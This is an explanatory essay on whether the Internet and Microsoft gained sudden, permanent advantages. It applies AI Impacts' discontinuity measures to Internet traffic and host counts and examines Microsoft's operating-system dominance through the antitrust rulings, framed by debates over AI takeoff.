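# Sudden advantage in computing history: the Internet, Microsoft, Google and Facebook

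## What would count as a sudden and permanent advantage?

The Internet, Microsoft, Google and Facebook are standard examples of a technology or firm that pulled far ahead of its rivals. The Internet joined separate computer networks into one worldwide network. Microsoft's Windows was the operating system on the great majority of personal computers in the 1990s. Google opened in 1998 and came to handle most of the world's web searches. Facebook began in 2004 as a website for Harvard students and grew into the largest social network. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued over whether these cases give any reason to expect one AI project to pull ahead of the rest.

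Many people who lived through these changes remember them as sudden because, within a few years, they were using something every day that they had never heard of before. That memory may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the product's quality, its number of users or the firm's power changed so quickly. A product can improve sharply while hardly anyone uses it, or gain users quickly when it is only slightly better than the last one. A firm can also serve nearly everyone in its own market without having much power over anyone outside it.

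### Four quantities that can jump

Technical performance is how well a product does its job on a stated measure, such as the number of useful pages among a search engine's first ten results. Market share is one supplier's fraction of all the use or sales in a market, so it can fall even as the supplier's number of users rises. For example, if a service grows from 10 million to 30 million users while its market grows from 20 million to 100 million, its users triple but its share drops from 50% to 30%. Control is the power to set terms for others, whether by raising prices, shutting out rivals or taking over a neighbouring industry.

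AI Impacts is a research group that collects historical cases of abrupt technological progress to judge whether AI might progress abruptly too. It met the same problem with the cotton gin, which pulls the seeds out of raw cotton. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight measures that a new gin might change, including how much cotton it can process per minute in a laboratory, how much users actually process per day, the cost of the work and the number of gins in use. A gin that doubles the laboratory figure but is used in only one barn barely changes the other measures.

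Even an invention as drastic as the atomic bomb can bring a sudden jump on one measure but not on another. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, all at once, in energy released per unit of weight. They brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, although AI Impacts calls its evidence on cost weak. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years' progress in the trend of American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015.

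The difference between market share and control also matters in law. In *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had to rule on whether Microsoft had broken competition law. The court treated a dominant share as evidence of monopoly power when barriers to entry protect it. These barriers are obstacles that stop new rivals from responding in time to a rise in price. A village's only baker has 100% of the village's bread trade, but he cannot raise his prices by much if anyone could open a second bakery within a month. Prices are also restrained when customers can switch to other products, so a share figure means little unless the market is defined to include reasonable substitutes.

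### Measuring a jump in years

An advance is only large or small against the pace that came before it. AI Impacts therefore converts each advance into years. The researchers work out the average yearly gain up to the last record, divide the new advance by that gain, and subtract the time that has passed since the last record:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years elapsed

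Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 30 units in one step. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 30 ÷ 2 = 15 years, so the measure has jumped about 15 years (14 if the step took a year). In AI Impacts' example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up doesn't count as a jump. If a measure stands still for a century and then gains exactly the progress it missed, the jump is zero.

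A discontinuity is a single step in a measured quantity that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. Ten events in its survey clearly passed the 100-year threshold. Its researchers also judge whether the earlier trend was regular enough for a break in it to be meaningful, and they call the discontinuity "robust" if it was.

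Many quantities in computing grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount, so jumps in them are measured in multiples. If a measure has doubled every two years and then grows eightfold overnight, it has made three doublings at once, or six years of progress. The result can depend heavily on which trend is assumed. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, based on Royal Navy warships. If they had been growing hyperbolically, with the percentage growth rate itself rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

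The score in years also doesn't measure how large an advance is. In 1889 the Eiffel Tower less than doubled the record for the tallest structure, from 169 to 300 metres, but AI Impacts scores it at roughly 10,000 years because the record had risen so slowly since antiquity. Pellets that researchers shot into space in 1957 multiplied the altitude record more than 600 times, but they score only 35 years because altitude records were already rising steeply.

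A jump is also different from a change of pace, though the two may happen together. When the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke the airspeed record in 1956, it raised the record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record also began to rise faster, from about 16 miles per hour a year before the flight to about 129 a year afterwards.

This measure is awkward to apply to computing firms. AI Impacts does not score a jump without at least two earlier data points, and a product in its second year has no trend of its own. Each product therefore has to be compared with the best product of the same kind at each earlier date, whoever made it. Ten years is also a very long time in this industry. The judges in the Microsoft case remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". A lead of two or three years may decide who wins a market and still fall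 far short of the ten-year threshold, so a finding of "no discontinuity" in performance does not show that the better product's lead was unimportant.

### Steady growth that looks sudden

Picture a service that 1% of a population uses, and whose users double every year.

| Year | Share of the population | Gain during the year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 |
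| 3 | 8% | 4 |
| 4 | 16% | 8 |
| 5 | 32% | 16 |
| 6 | 64% | 32 |

The growth rate stays constant, but half of the users join in the sixth year. Someone who first notices the service when 8% of the population uses it will see it spread to most of the population within three years.

By AI Impacts' method, the jump is zero because every doubling lands exactly on the exponential trend. Even an observer who wrongly drew a straight line through the first five years, at 6.2 percentage points a year, would measure the sixth year as a jump of only about four years' progress (32 ÷ 6.2, less the year that passed). The doubling cannot continue, because one more would put the service at 128% of the population. Real adoption curves flatten as non-users run out, forming an S-shape that is slow at both ends and steep in the middle, which is the part people remember.

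Something close to this happened to the world's stored information, which went from about 0.8% digital in 1986 to 94% in 2007, according to Science News' *The numbers prove it*. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), the study behind those shares, estimates that the total stored grew by 23% a year and that digital formats have held the majority since the early 2000s. Together these figures imply that digital storage grew by a little over 50% a year on average for two decades. Steady growth at that rate would be enough to explain the shift, although data from two endpoints cannot rule out a leap in between. Many manufacturers made the discs and drives, so no single one of them won the near-total victory that the technology did.

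### What holds users in place

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. The usual example is the telephone, because each new subscriber gives existing subscribers one more person to call. The D.C. Circuit used this example in its Microsoft ruling.

A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or contacts by moving to a rival. A customer who wants to change banks has to redirect a salary, the rent and a dozen bills, and may stay with a worse bank to avoid the trouble. Multi-homing is using several competing services at once, as when a shopper carries two brands of payment card and pays with whichever the shop accepts.

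Network effects favour whichever product is already ahead. Switching costs protect any established supplier, even one with little or no network effect, such as a bank. Multi-homing, which means using competing products at the same time, works against both, because a user who can add the newcomer without dropping the leader loses very little by trying it.

The judges wrote that where network effects are strong, one product or standard tends towards dominance, and firms compete "for the field" instead of within it. They added that this dominance may be temporary when technology changes quickly, because an innovation may alter the field altogether. Microsoft argued that the market for operating systems fit this description. The court did not need to decide whether Microsoft was right. It reported no consensus among scholars, some of whom suggested that network effects and rapid innovation roughly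 offset each other.

### Three grades of lasting advantage

The mildest kind of lasting advantage is to lead a market for some years while its technology stays broadly the same. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, uses the term "first-mover advantage" for an initial lead that is limited in time. Such a lead can still be worth a fortune.

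It is harder to keep leading a market after its technology changes, so a company that does has a stronger advantage. A camera maker that dominates film has this advantage only if it also dominates digital photography. Its brand and shops may still be useful then, but its film factory may be worthless, and its share of the film market is not enough to tell which strengths will last.

A decisive strategic advantage is a much higher standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a set of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, argues that being "merely much more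 powerful" than an opponent is not enough either, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the far stronger side failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

Even the best historical candidates are disputed. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, and others replied that disease and local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. The same participant suggested the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing to the German invasion, and that the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace found the atomic case plausible but observed that the United States was already a large part of the world,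 and that any small group would have found it hard to gain an advantage the same way.

A firm can hold 95% of a market and still have to obey a court. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to start taking everyone else's without serious consequences.

Sytsma describes an economic counterpart to Bostrom's idea, a "decisive economic advantage", in which capability, use and investment reinforce one another until a rival can no longer restore the balance. His model concerns rival economies with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any work humans can do), so its results do not apply to firms that sell software or advertising. But his definition suggests checking whether the gap between leader and follower is widening or narrowing, which a single year's market share cannot show. These firms' histories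 cover a few decades at most, so they can show whether a lead has ended yet and what it has survived so far, but not whether it is permanent.

### Questions for each case

The full claim that one technical leap brought permanent dominance needs support on all of the following points. A case that is strong on one may still fail on another.

1. Which moved first: performance, users, market share or control? Did any of them make a single step worth ten years or more at the earlier pace?
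2. Did the product's technical lead come from one large advance or from many small ones, and how far behind was the nearest rival?
3. What turned the lead into most of the market? Quality, network effects, switching costs and a lack of multi-homing are all candidates, and so are contracts that put a product in front of users before they choose.
4. How long did the lead last, and did it survive a change in the technology?
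5. Did the leader gain control over rivals or over other industries, and could courts and governments still restrain it?

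## Did the Internet arrive as a jump, and did anyone own it?

The Internet was more than twenty years old when most people first heard of it. Its ancestor, ARPANET, linked four American research sites in 1969, and the general public began using the Internet in the mid-1990s. Different groups took the steps in between, usually to solve a practical problem of their own. *Growth of the Internet*, by Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T Labs (2001), gives a short history of these steps and the best-known estimates of how fast traffic grew.

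### Packets and a common envelope

An ordinary telephone call in the 1960s held a circuit open between two people for as long as they talked, including the silences. Packet switching lets many senders share one line. The sending computer cuts a message into short blocks, called packets, and writes the destination address on each one. Switching computers along the route read the address and pass the packet on, and the receiving computer puts the packets back in order.

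Several people worked out the theory of packet switching in the early 1960s, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory built an experimental packet network while the Americans were still planning theirs. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, paid for ARPANET. The engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) built its switching computers.

Packet switching's backers expected it to cope better with faults than the telephone system and to waste less line capacity, but it was no great leap in either respect. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, the telephone network was still more reliable in about 2000, and data networks left more of their capacity idle. ARPANET's great success was email, which its designers had not planned. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson of BBN wrote a program for sending messages across the network. By 1973 email made up three-quarters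 of the traffic, although ARPANET had only about 2,000 users.

ARPANET was still a single network, and other packet networks used different equipment and rules. In 1974 the engineers Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a design for joining them, which developed into the pair of protocols (rules for exchanging data) known as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol, IP, sets a common format for packets and addresses, but each network can carry the packets in its own way, by radio, satellite or telephone wire. Where two networks meet, a machine now called a router reads each packet's address and passes the packet on.

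The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at the two ends of a connection. The sender numbers the pieces of data, the receiver confirms which ones have arrived, and the sender resends any that went missing. Because the end computers do this checking, the networks between them don't have to be reliable or similar to each other. A university that wants to join needs a block of addresses, a router and a link to any connected network. It can keep its own cables and machines, and nobody else has to change theirs. Each newcomer also gives every existing member more computers to reach, which is a network effect.

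ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, and some historians count that as the birth of the Internet. The domain name system, developed at about the same time, let people type names instead of numerical addresses.

### From universities to the public

In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, created NSFNET, a network connecting five supercomputer centres. It made TCP/IP compulsory, and universities joined in large numbers. The network's main links, or backbone, first ran at 56 kilobits per second, about the speed of a good home modem in the late 1990s. The NSF began moving the backbone to links of 1.5 megabits per second in 1988 and 45 megabits in 1991. Each upgrade made the links almost thirty times faster, so capacity rose in sharp steps, while traffic rose much more smoothly.

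ARPANET closed in 1990. Commercial access providers appeared the next year and set up an exchange to pass traffic to each other, and the NSF lifted its restriction on commercial use. In 1995 the NSF retired its own backbone and left long-distance traffic to competing companies.

Meanwhile Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the European physics laboratory CERN, had invented the World Wide Web, a system of pages joined by links. The Web ran over TCP/IP, as email did, so it needed no new network. In 1993 the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that made the Web easy to use and showed pictures alongside text. Mosaic led to Netscape, the browser company that Microsoft soon set out to beat.

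Mosaic is the best candidate for a sudden change in this history. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that the Web became the largest source of backbone traffic less than 18 months after Mosaic's first release. At the end of 1994, the Web reportedly made up more than half of the traffic on commercial backbones but was only approaching 20% on NSFNET, where universities dominated.

### What the counts show

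The longest series is a count of hosts, meaning computers with an Internet address. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, took his early figures from the official list of hosts and the later ones from a program that searched the domain name system. He found 213 hosts in August 1981, 1,961 in October 1985, 159,000 in October 1989 and 727,000 in January 1992. On average, the number grew about 2.2-fold a year, doubling every ten or eleven months.

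In Lottor's figures, the fastest growth over about a year came in 1987, when hardly anyone outside research had heard of the Internet. The host count rose from 5,089 to 28,174 in thirteen months. Lottor's program could not yet read the whole domain system, so better counting may explain part of the rise. Even if the whole rise was real, it put the network less than two years ahead of its earlier pace.

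Host counts are rough. Lottor treated his as a minimum because his program could not get data from about 800 of 17,000 domains. *About the Internet Domain Survey*, from the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), explains that by July 1997 the survey could read only 75% of domains. ISC, which had taken over the counting, changed the method in 1998 and adjusted older figures upwards so they could be compared with the new ones. Host counts also don't measure the number of users, since several people may share a computer.

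The table lists host counts alongside Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates of traffic on American backbones. The host counts are Lottor's up to 1991 and, after that, the ISC figures printed by Computerworld. A terabyte is a million megabytes.

| End of year | Hosts (millions) | Traffic (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 1.31 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 2.21 | 8.3 |
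| 1994 | 5.85 | 16.3 |
| 1995 | 14.35 | unknown |
| 1996 | 21.82 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 29.67 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 43.23 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 72.40 | 10,000–16,000 |

In March 1995 Tony Rutkowski of the Internet Society estimated that 9,500 hosts were joining the Internet every day, nearly twice as many as it had in total in November 1986. He added in *Current User Growth of the Internet* (1995) that journalists, officials and investors were asking him about its growth about two dozen times a day.

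The growth rate of Internet hosts slowed after 2000. InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* reports that the number of hosts rose 51.3% between 2000 and 2001 and 36.3% in the year to January 2005.

### Was 1995–96 a discontinuity?

Traffic doubled every year from 1990 to 1994 and then grew roughly a hundredfold in two years. Coffman and Odlyzko name four connected causes. Browsers became easy enough for people who had avoided computers. Customers of older online services, chiefly AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy, began using the Internet. These people moved from plain text to pages full of graphics, so each received data perhaps ten times as fast. Flat monthly fees replaced hourly charges, after which the average user spent three times as long online.

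All this could happen quickly because the telephone network was already in place. The Internet was so small by comparison that the data AT&T used just to control and bill long-distance calls probably exceeded all traffic on the NSF backbone at its peak.

Traffic rose from 16.3 to about 1,500 terabytes a month in two years, a factor of 92, or about six and a half doublings. At the earlier pace of one doubling a year, that growth would have taken six and a half years. The jump therefore put traffic about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

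The estimate for 1996 is uncertain, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. A ten-year jump would have required traffic to double twelve times in the two years, to about 67,000 terabytes a month. All long-distance telephone calls in the United States came to only 53,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. The missing figure for 1995 doesn't matter much either. If all the growth had come in 1996, the jump would be five and a half years.

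The choice of trend matters far more. An exponential trend describes the figures better than a straight line, because the quantity had just doubled four times in a row, and AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends even in doubtful cases. A straight line through the figures for 1990 to 1994 would give a jump of nearly 400 years. AI Impacts' study of telecommunications performance found likely no discontinuities in the measures it examined, although the page carries a warning about uncorrected errors.

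The number of hosts grew in a much smaller burst than traffic did. It grew about 6.5-fold between the start of 1994 and the start of 1996, which put it a little over one year ahead of its previous trend. Traffic at some well-connected institutions had no burst at all. Traffic from the Internet to the University of Waterloo in Canada doubled every year throughout the period, and so did traffic on Merit, a network for schools and universities in Michigan. People who already had good connections did not suddenly change how much they used them, so most of the extra traffic seems to have come from newcomers.

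After 1996, traffic went back to roughly doubling every year. At the end of 2000 it was between 13 and 23 times its level four years earlier, and doubling every year would have made it 16 times. The burst had put the Internet several years ahead of its earlier trend but did not make it grow faster afterwards.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many people in the industry believed the burst had never ended. Executives, officials and investors kept saying that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days.

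Coffman and Odlyzko refuted this with simple arithmetic. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold each year. If the 15 terabytes a month on the NSF backbone in late 1994 had grown at that rate, American backbones would have carried about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each of the country's 150 million users would have received 5 megabits per second, day and night. Most people had modems that ran at 28 kilobits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

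The 100-day version is almost as absurd. It gives about 60 million terabytes a month, while Coffman and Odlyzko estimate the real figure at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes.

Coffman and Odlyzko's evidence for yearly doubling after 1996 is weaker than their case against the myth. The NSF had published precise figures for its backbone, but the companies that replaced it mostly kept theirs private, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to use data from universities, research networks, a few firms and the Australian carrier Telstra. By "doubling" they mean anything from 70% to 150% growth a year. The consulting firm RHK estimated growth of about 200% a year, a tripling, which is still far below the twelvefold yearly growth that doubling every 100 days implies.

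The lack of data helped the myth survive. Slides from CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, suggest that traffic doubled every 90 days for "maybe a few months" in 1995 and 1996, and that there had been no real traffic data since. A post on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, adds that companies rushed to install new capacity in 1997 and 1998, after the burst in traffic was over, and that this made the myth more believable.

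It was easy to confuse a network's capacity with its use. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to North America, and reported in a press release that use was "brisk" and that afternoon peaks nearly filled the new line. But traffic from the United States rose by less than a third, according to the daily records.

Odlyzko observes that investors who believed the myth that the Internet grew sixteenfold every year could conclude that the first company into any new business would have an unbeatable advantage, and that no price was too high to pay for it. He thinks this may have helped inflate the boom in technology shares. In his view, most new products still took about a decade to reach a large part of society, and the Web and its browsers were the notable exception.

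### Why the builders did not keep it

The Internet's builders had a long head start. ARPA had run a packet network since 1969, and BBN, which had built its switches, opened a commercial network called Telenet. But neither came to control the Internet, largely because of how it was built.

Anyone could read and use the rules. ARPA paid three separate teams to write software for TCP, and within about a year they had three versions that could exchange data with each other. A company that tried to charge heavily for its own version would have had to compete with other versions that did the same job. CERN likewise gave up its rights to the basic Web software in 1993, so browser makers owed it no fee.

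Public funding also gave the agencies in charge little reason to keep control of the Internet. ARPA and the NSF wanted researchers to share computers, and neither had shareholders who would gain from a monopoly. The NSF withdrew in 1995 without selling the Internet to a single buyer. Several companies already ran backbones by then, and they exchanged traffic because each company's customers wanted to reach the others' customers.

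The largest of these was UUNet, part of the telephone company WorldCom. Observers often credited it with more than 30% of the world's backbone traffic, but WorldCom earned only $2.5 billion from business Internet connections in 2000, when the American telephone industry took in about $300 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and the Internet kept working without interruption.

The market did tip towards the Internet, but the Internet was a shared standard that no one owned. As late as 1993 and 1994, planners expected the "information superhighway" to be a patchwork of different networks, and AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy each ran a private service. Connecting to the Internet let their customers reach far more people and pages than any one service could offer. By 1992 most commercial email carriers in the United States had already connected, and the big online services followed. Odlyzko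 attributes the Internet's success over the telephone network to its open standards, which let other people develop new services quickly.

The history cannot show how much each of these conditions mattered, because they were all present at once. A privately owned network with public protocols might also have stayed open, or its owner might have closed it once everyone had joined.

### Did the United States pull ahead?

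Nobody owned the Internet, but the United States might still have gained an outsized lead from it, and host counts support that idea. In January 1992, about two-thirds of the hosts Lottor counted had addresses ending in edu, com, gov or mil, which Americans used far more than anyone else. For 2001, the International Telecommunication Union put 106.2 million of the world's 141 million hosts in the United States, according to figures collected by Caslon, an Australian guide to Internet statistics. That is 75% of hosts, compared with an American share of about a third of the world economy.

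Foreign companies also use com addresses, so such counts can overstate the American share. A Computerworld ranking from around 2000 understated it. The ranking put Finland first in hosts per head, with one for every eight people, but it relied on national endings such as fi, so it missed most American machines. The 2001 figure implies more than one host for every three Americans.

The United States therefore had a large lead in Internet use that lasted through the 1990s, but this lead didn't keep other countries out. ARPANET had links to England and Norway by 1973. A 1992 post on the Commercialization & Privatization of the Internet mailing list reported that the number of European hosts had quadrupled in 1991, while the world total roughly doubled. China's international Internet capacity grew about fourfold a year between June 1998 and December 2000, from a very low base. These countries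 used the same protocols as the Americans, and American users gained from every foreign site that joined.

The US government kept one form of control over the Internet until 2016, through the Commerce Department's contract for administering top-level names and addresses. The contract gave the government a say in this central directory, but not ownership of the networks or of what people sent across them.

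### Where the profits went

A stronger version of the counter-claim concerns American firms that built services on the network. Businesses had to invent uses for the Web before they could profit from it, which economists call co-invention. In the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025) studied who gained from co-invention on the Web and on mobile phones.

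Their model gives each firm two options. Incremental co-invention adds the new technology to an existing business, as when a shop builds an app. It is cheap and fairly safe, but its return is small and proportional to the size of that business. Novel co-invention creates a new kind of product or service. It costs a lot and usually fails, but the return on a success can be enormous.

If every firm in an industry makes only incremental changes, each might gain 2%, 3% or 4%, but none should gain 50%. Big firms would then have the biggest websites simply because they were already big. The researchers tested this by comparing the 1993 audiences of more than 2,000 American radio stations and about 100 newspapers with their online audiences in 2013. As expected, stations with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences. Newspapers fit less well, because those with large circulations gained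 more than their proportional share of online readers.

They then collected data on about 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps in 2013 and classified the co-invention behind each as incremental or novel. According to Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study, incremental co-invention accounted for only about 6% of the value. Even if all the value in the many small firms outside the sample were incremental, the incremental share would stay below 18%. Retail and four related media and entertainment industries produced 97% of the value from novel co-invention, and targeted advertising contributed the most. Health care and most of manufacturing were absent.

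Novel successes also clustered in a few places, mainly around San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Los Angeles, where firms could hire people with the right technical or entertainment skills. Incremental work was much more widely spread because it took place where businesses already existed. The published list of locations includes only American areas, so it shows concentration within the United States but not how far the country led others.

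These results fit the history of the network. Open standards stopped any one firm from owning the Internet, but they did not spread the profits evenly among the firms that used it. The study measures private value, or what firms gained, and leaves out what users gained from free email or cheaper goods. Because it samples the leading sites in a single year, it also cannot show how long their lead would last. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, grew very quickly with a new kind of disappearing message, but its time at the top was brief once larger rivals had copied the idea. Netflix needed more than seven years to find a reliable way to move from posting DVDs to streaming films. Some of the winners bought their success, as Google did when it acquired YouTube after failing to build a similar service.

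## How did Microsoft come to dominate personal computers in the 1990s?

Many companies built personal computers to one common design, much as many networks joined the Internet under common rules. But a single company, Microsoft, owned an essential part of that design, the operating system that nearly all of these computers used. An operating system manages a computer's memory, disks and screen, and other programs, called applications, rely on it to run.

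### The IBM contract

In 1980 IBM, then the world's largest computer company, wanted to release a personal computer quickly, so it bought most of the parts and software from other firms. Microsoft, a small company known for its versions of the programming language BASIC, agreed to supply the operating system, although it did not have one. It bought a simple system from Seattle Computer Products for less than $100,000 and adapted it. The system imitated CP/M, the leading operating system on earlier small computers, so it was not much of a technical advance.

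Microsoft's fortune came from keeping the right, in its contract with IBM, to license the operating system to other manufacturers. IBM could sell the system with its own computers as PC DOS, while Microsoft licensed it to others as MS-DOS. In 1981 this right looked much less valuable than it turned out to be, because nobody else made a computer like IBM's yet.

IBM's customers could also choose a new version of CP/M, but it cost $240 and PC DOS cost $40, and most chose PC DOS. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999) in the government's case against Microsoft, IBM's decision to install Microsoft's system made it the predominant one on Intel-compatible PCs, which are built around Intel's processors or equivalent ones.

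Other companies then copied IBM's computer. They could buy every part except a small built-in program that started the machine and controlled its hardware. Compaq wrote its own version without copying IBM's code, and in 1983 it began selling computers that ran the same applications. Dozens of firms followed. Whenever a customer bought one of these "clones", IBM lost a sale and Microsoft gained a licence fee. Tech Insider's *Microcomputer Software Field Is Narrowing to Three*, a 1987 press article, calls this income an "annuity" and reports that Microsoft was using it to move into word processing and spreadsheets.

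MS-DOS changed far less in these years than Microsoft's position did. MS-DOS users still typed commands, while owners of Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984, clicked on icons with a mouse.

### From MS-DOS to Windows 95

Microsoft released Windows in 1985 to give PCs a similar graphical interface. It was still a layer on top of MS-DOS rather than an operating system. It ran slowly on the computers of the day, its windows could not overlap, and few applications used it. A second version in 1987 allowed overlapping windows but did not sell much better. As a hedge, Microsoft was also helping IBM write OS/2, a complete replacement for MS-DOS.

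Windows 3.0, released in 1990, was the first version to become popular. It looked much better than earlier versions, and on newer Intel processors it let applications use far more memory than the 640 kilobytes MS-DOS normally allowed. Faster hardware, made by other companies, had also removed much of the delay in using Windows. People could still run their MS-DOS programs, so they could try the new interface without giving up software they had already bought.

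Windows 95 took over more of MS-DOS's work and ran larger, more modern applications. Microsoft presented it as the first system for Intel-compatible PCs with the integrated features of the Macintosh. The method for measuring jumps compares each product with the best one from any maker, and by that standard Windows 95 was mostly catching up with the Macintosh, a design over ten years old.

Its sales did not break the earlier trend either. *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018) compiles worldwide unit sales for Windows and the main office programs that ran on it. An office suite is a package with at least a word processor and a spreadsheet.

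| Year | Windows systems (millions) | Growth on previous year | Office suites (millions) | Word processors and spreadsheets sold separately (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11.1 | – | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| 1993 | 18.2 | 65% | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| 1994 | 32.1 | 76% | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 1995 | 54.4 | 69% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| 1996 | 68.1 | 25% | 26.8 | 6.4 |
| 1997 | 78.4 | 15% | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 1998 | 89.5 | 14% | 38.8 | 4.5 |

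Sales grew fastest in 1994, the year before Windows 95 came out. Windows 95 was on sale for only the last four months of 1995, but growth slowed sharply even in 1996, its first full year. Many existing users were in no rush to upgrade. In a 1997 survey published in the Journal of Accountancy, 61% of computers in government offices ran Windows 3.x and 31% ran Windows 95.

Judge Jackson found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs was above 90% in every year of the decade before 1999, and at least 95% in the last couple of years. Its share would still be well above 80% if Macintoshes were included. Other figures are a little lower. In 1994 the US Department of Justice put Microsoft's share at "79-plus percent". *Accidental Empires, Chapter 16* (Cringely, 2013), written in 1996, gives 85% of all the world's computers. The Justice Department's figure is hard to reconcile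 with the judge's, so the department may have counted licences differently.

By the judge's count, Microsoft already had more than 90% of the operating-system market before Windows 3.0 existed. Windows let Microsoft keep that market through a change in technology that might otherwise have given it to Apple or IBM.

### The applications barrier to entry

Judge Jackson's explanation for Microsoft's hold on the market begins with what people want from an operating system. He reasoned that they buy it mainly to run applications, including some they don't need yet, and want to be sure that new versions of those applications will keep coming.

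An application is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, and its developers cannot recover the money if it fails, so they want to sell as many copies as possible. A program written for one operating system will not usually run on another until its developers adapt it, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore write first, and often only, for the system with the most users. Their programs attract more users to that system, which in turn attracts more developers.

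This cycle worked against any new operating system, even an excellent one, because users avoided systems with few programs and developers avoided systems with few users. If a thousand developers wrote for a new system, it might attract enough users to repay them all, but a developer who moved alone would probably lose money, so each waited for the others. The newcomer could not realistically pay them all to start, because Windows had more than 70,000 applications and matching them would have cost far more than the new system could earn. Judge Jackson called this problem the applications barrier to entry.

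He did consider ways around the barrier. The first word processor on a new system has no competition there, which gives some developers a reason to move early. But once each of the main categories has an application, that reason disappears and the system may stall. A rival could also imitate the interfaces through which applications call on Windows, so that Windows programs would run on its own system. But there were thousands of these interfaces and Microsoft kept adding more, and IBM failed when it tried this approach in the mid-1990s.

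Microsoft did not face the same barrier when it replaced its own products. Each new version of Windows could run programs written for the previous one, so customers could upgrade before any applications had been written for the new version.

The best evidence is IBM's OS/2 Warp, released in late 1994. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers. At its peak, Warp had about 2,500 applications and 10% of the market for Intel-compatible PCs, but in 1996 IBM stopped asking developers to write for it. Apple had more than 12,000 applications and still could not offer most Windows users a realistic alternative, though this is weaker evidence because Apple's computers also cost considerably more.

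The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, dispute that this was a true barrier. They argue that every supplier has to persuade users and developers to adopt its system, and that Microsoft once had to do it too. Judge Jackson answered that Microsoft had never had to do it against a single competitor that already supplied most of the market. That difference is real, and it comes from when Microsoft entered the market rather than how good its system was.

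### Charging for every machine

Most people used the operating system that came with their computer. Manufacturers chose that system, and Microsoft's contracts influenced their choice.

Woroch, Warren-Boulton and Baseman, in *Exclusionary Behavior in the Market for Operating System Software*, examined the "per-processor" licence, under which a manufacturer paid Microsoft for every computer it shipped, not for every copy of MS-DOS it installed. Suppose Microsoft charged $20 per computer and a rival system cost $15. A manufacturer that paid by the copy would save $5 by installing the rival. Under a per-processor licence it would still owe Microsoft $20, so installing the rival would add $15 to its costs, which would be hard to justify even if the rival system was better and cheaper. Some contracts also required manufacturers to pay for a minimum number of licences, which made it even more expensive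 to buy some of their operating systems from a rival.

The Department of Justice filed a complaint against these practices on July 15, 1994, and settled the case the same day. European regulators reached a similar agreement with Microsoft. The US settlement banned per-processor licences and minimum commitments and, according to digitalresearch.biz's *Microsoft, the Department of Justice and the Consent Decree of 1994*, limited contracts to one year. Microsoft had to treat existing per-processor contracts as "per-system" ones, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1994). A manufacturer could then avoid the fee by selling a separate model without Microsoft's software.

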